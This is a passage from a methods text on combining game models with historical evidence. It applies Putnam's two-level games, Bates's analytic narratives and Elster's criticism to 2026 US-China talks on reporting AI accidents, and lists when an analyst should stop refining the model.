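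Even a good interview needs checking against later events. Yuyuan Tantian reported that people connected with the Chinese negotiators blamed a shortage of time for the lack of detail in September and expected to take up specific issues in November. If time was the only obstacle, details should have followed. The public accounts of Shenzhen contained none. This is evidence that the sides also disagreed, but it is weak because officials could have settled the details in private.

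The analyst also has to ask who could block each option at home, as in Putnam's two-level games. Trump could set up a channel without a vote in Congress, but a binding limit on American companies would probably need a new law. That difference may explain the result better than any single payoff assigned to the United States. The Star's *Trump eyes China after brief Manila stop, seeking chemistry with Xi* (2026) also reported a cabinet rift over China policy just before the Shenzhen meeting.

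People sometimes try to get around a domestic obstacle by proposing another option. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that California could build trust with China first if federal cooperation was slow. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, wanted the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither proposal fits a table in which two national governments each choose between two speeds. An analyst can keep a dated list of such proposals and add one to the model once someone with authority takes it up.

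### Joining a game to a history

*Analytic Narratives* (1998), by Robert Bates and four colleagues, set out a method for combining a game with a detailed history. The researcher studies the case closely, identifies the actors and their choices, and builds a game to explain what happened. The researcher then checks whether the people involved had the beliefs and options that the game requires. If they didn't, the researcher changes the game and looks for new evidence.

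Bates used this approach to study the International Coffee Agreement of 1962. Coffee exporters wanted quotas to raise the price, but each could gain by selling more than its share. The United States helped enforce the quotas, although it was the largest importer and its own consumers paid more. A game about coffee revenue can't explain why. The history shows that Washington feared the spread of communism in Latin America after the Cuban revolution, and this supplies the missing payoff.

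In the best-known criticism, *Rational Choice History*, Jon Elster (2000) argued that the contributors often lacked independent evidence for the motives and beliefs in their models, and that they too readily treated groups as single rational actors. A game fitted to a known outcome may therefore be only a plausible story. Bates and his colleagues defended the method by arguing that a formal model makes its assumptions explicit and has further implications that researchers can check.

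Both points apply to the game of warning or hiding. It fits the events of 2026, since both governments accepted a channel and left out any penalty for silence, but this is weak evidence because the game was built after those events. The game also implies that each government will report accidents the other would notice anyway and hide many of the rest. Nobody yet knows whether this is true, and leaked records or later investigations could show otherwise. To answer Elster, an analyst would also need minutes or interviews showing that officials worried about embarrassment and secrets when they designed the channel.

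### When to stop refining the model

An analyst should put the model aside and turn to documents, interviews and case histories when any of these conditions holds.

- The recommendation stays the same for every plausible value of the remaining terms.
- The governments disagree about what an action is, such as what counts as an incident, and not about how much it is worth.
- The next term depends on something only the participants know, such as whether anyone tied AI to tariffs.
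- Negotiators keep adding options that the table lacks.
- The analyst is adding payoffs only to explain moves that have already happened.

Qualitative researchers, like modellers, should say which sources they chose, what they assume about them, and what evidence would prove them wrong. For example, a historian might conclude that in 2026 the two governments agreed to manage accidents in the AI race but did not agree to slow it down. That conclusion assumes that the published statements include the most important commitments. It would be refuted by proof that the governments had confidentially agreed to limit training, or that either had delayed a major AI project because of a promise made in the talks.
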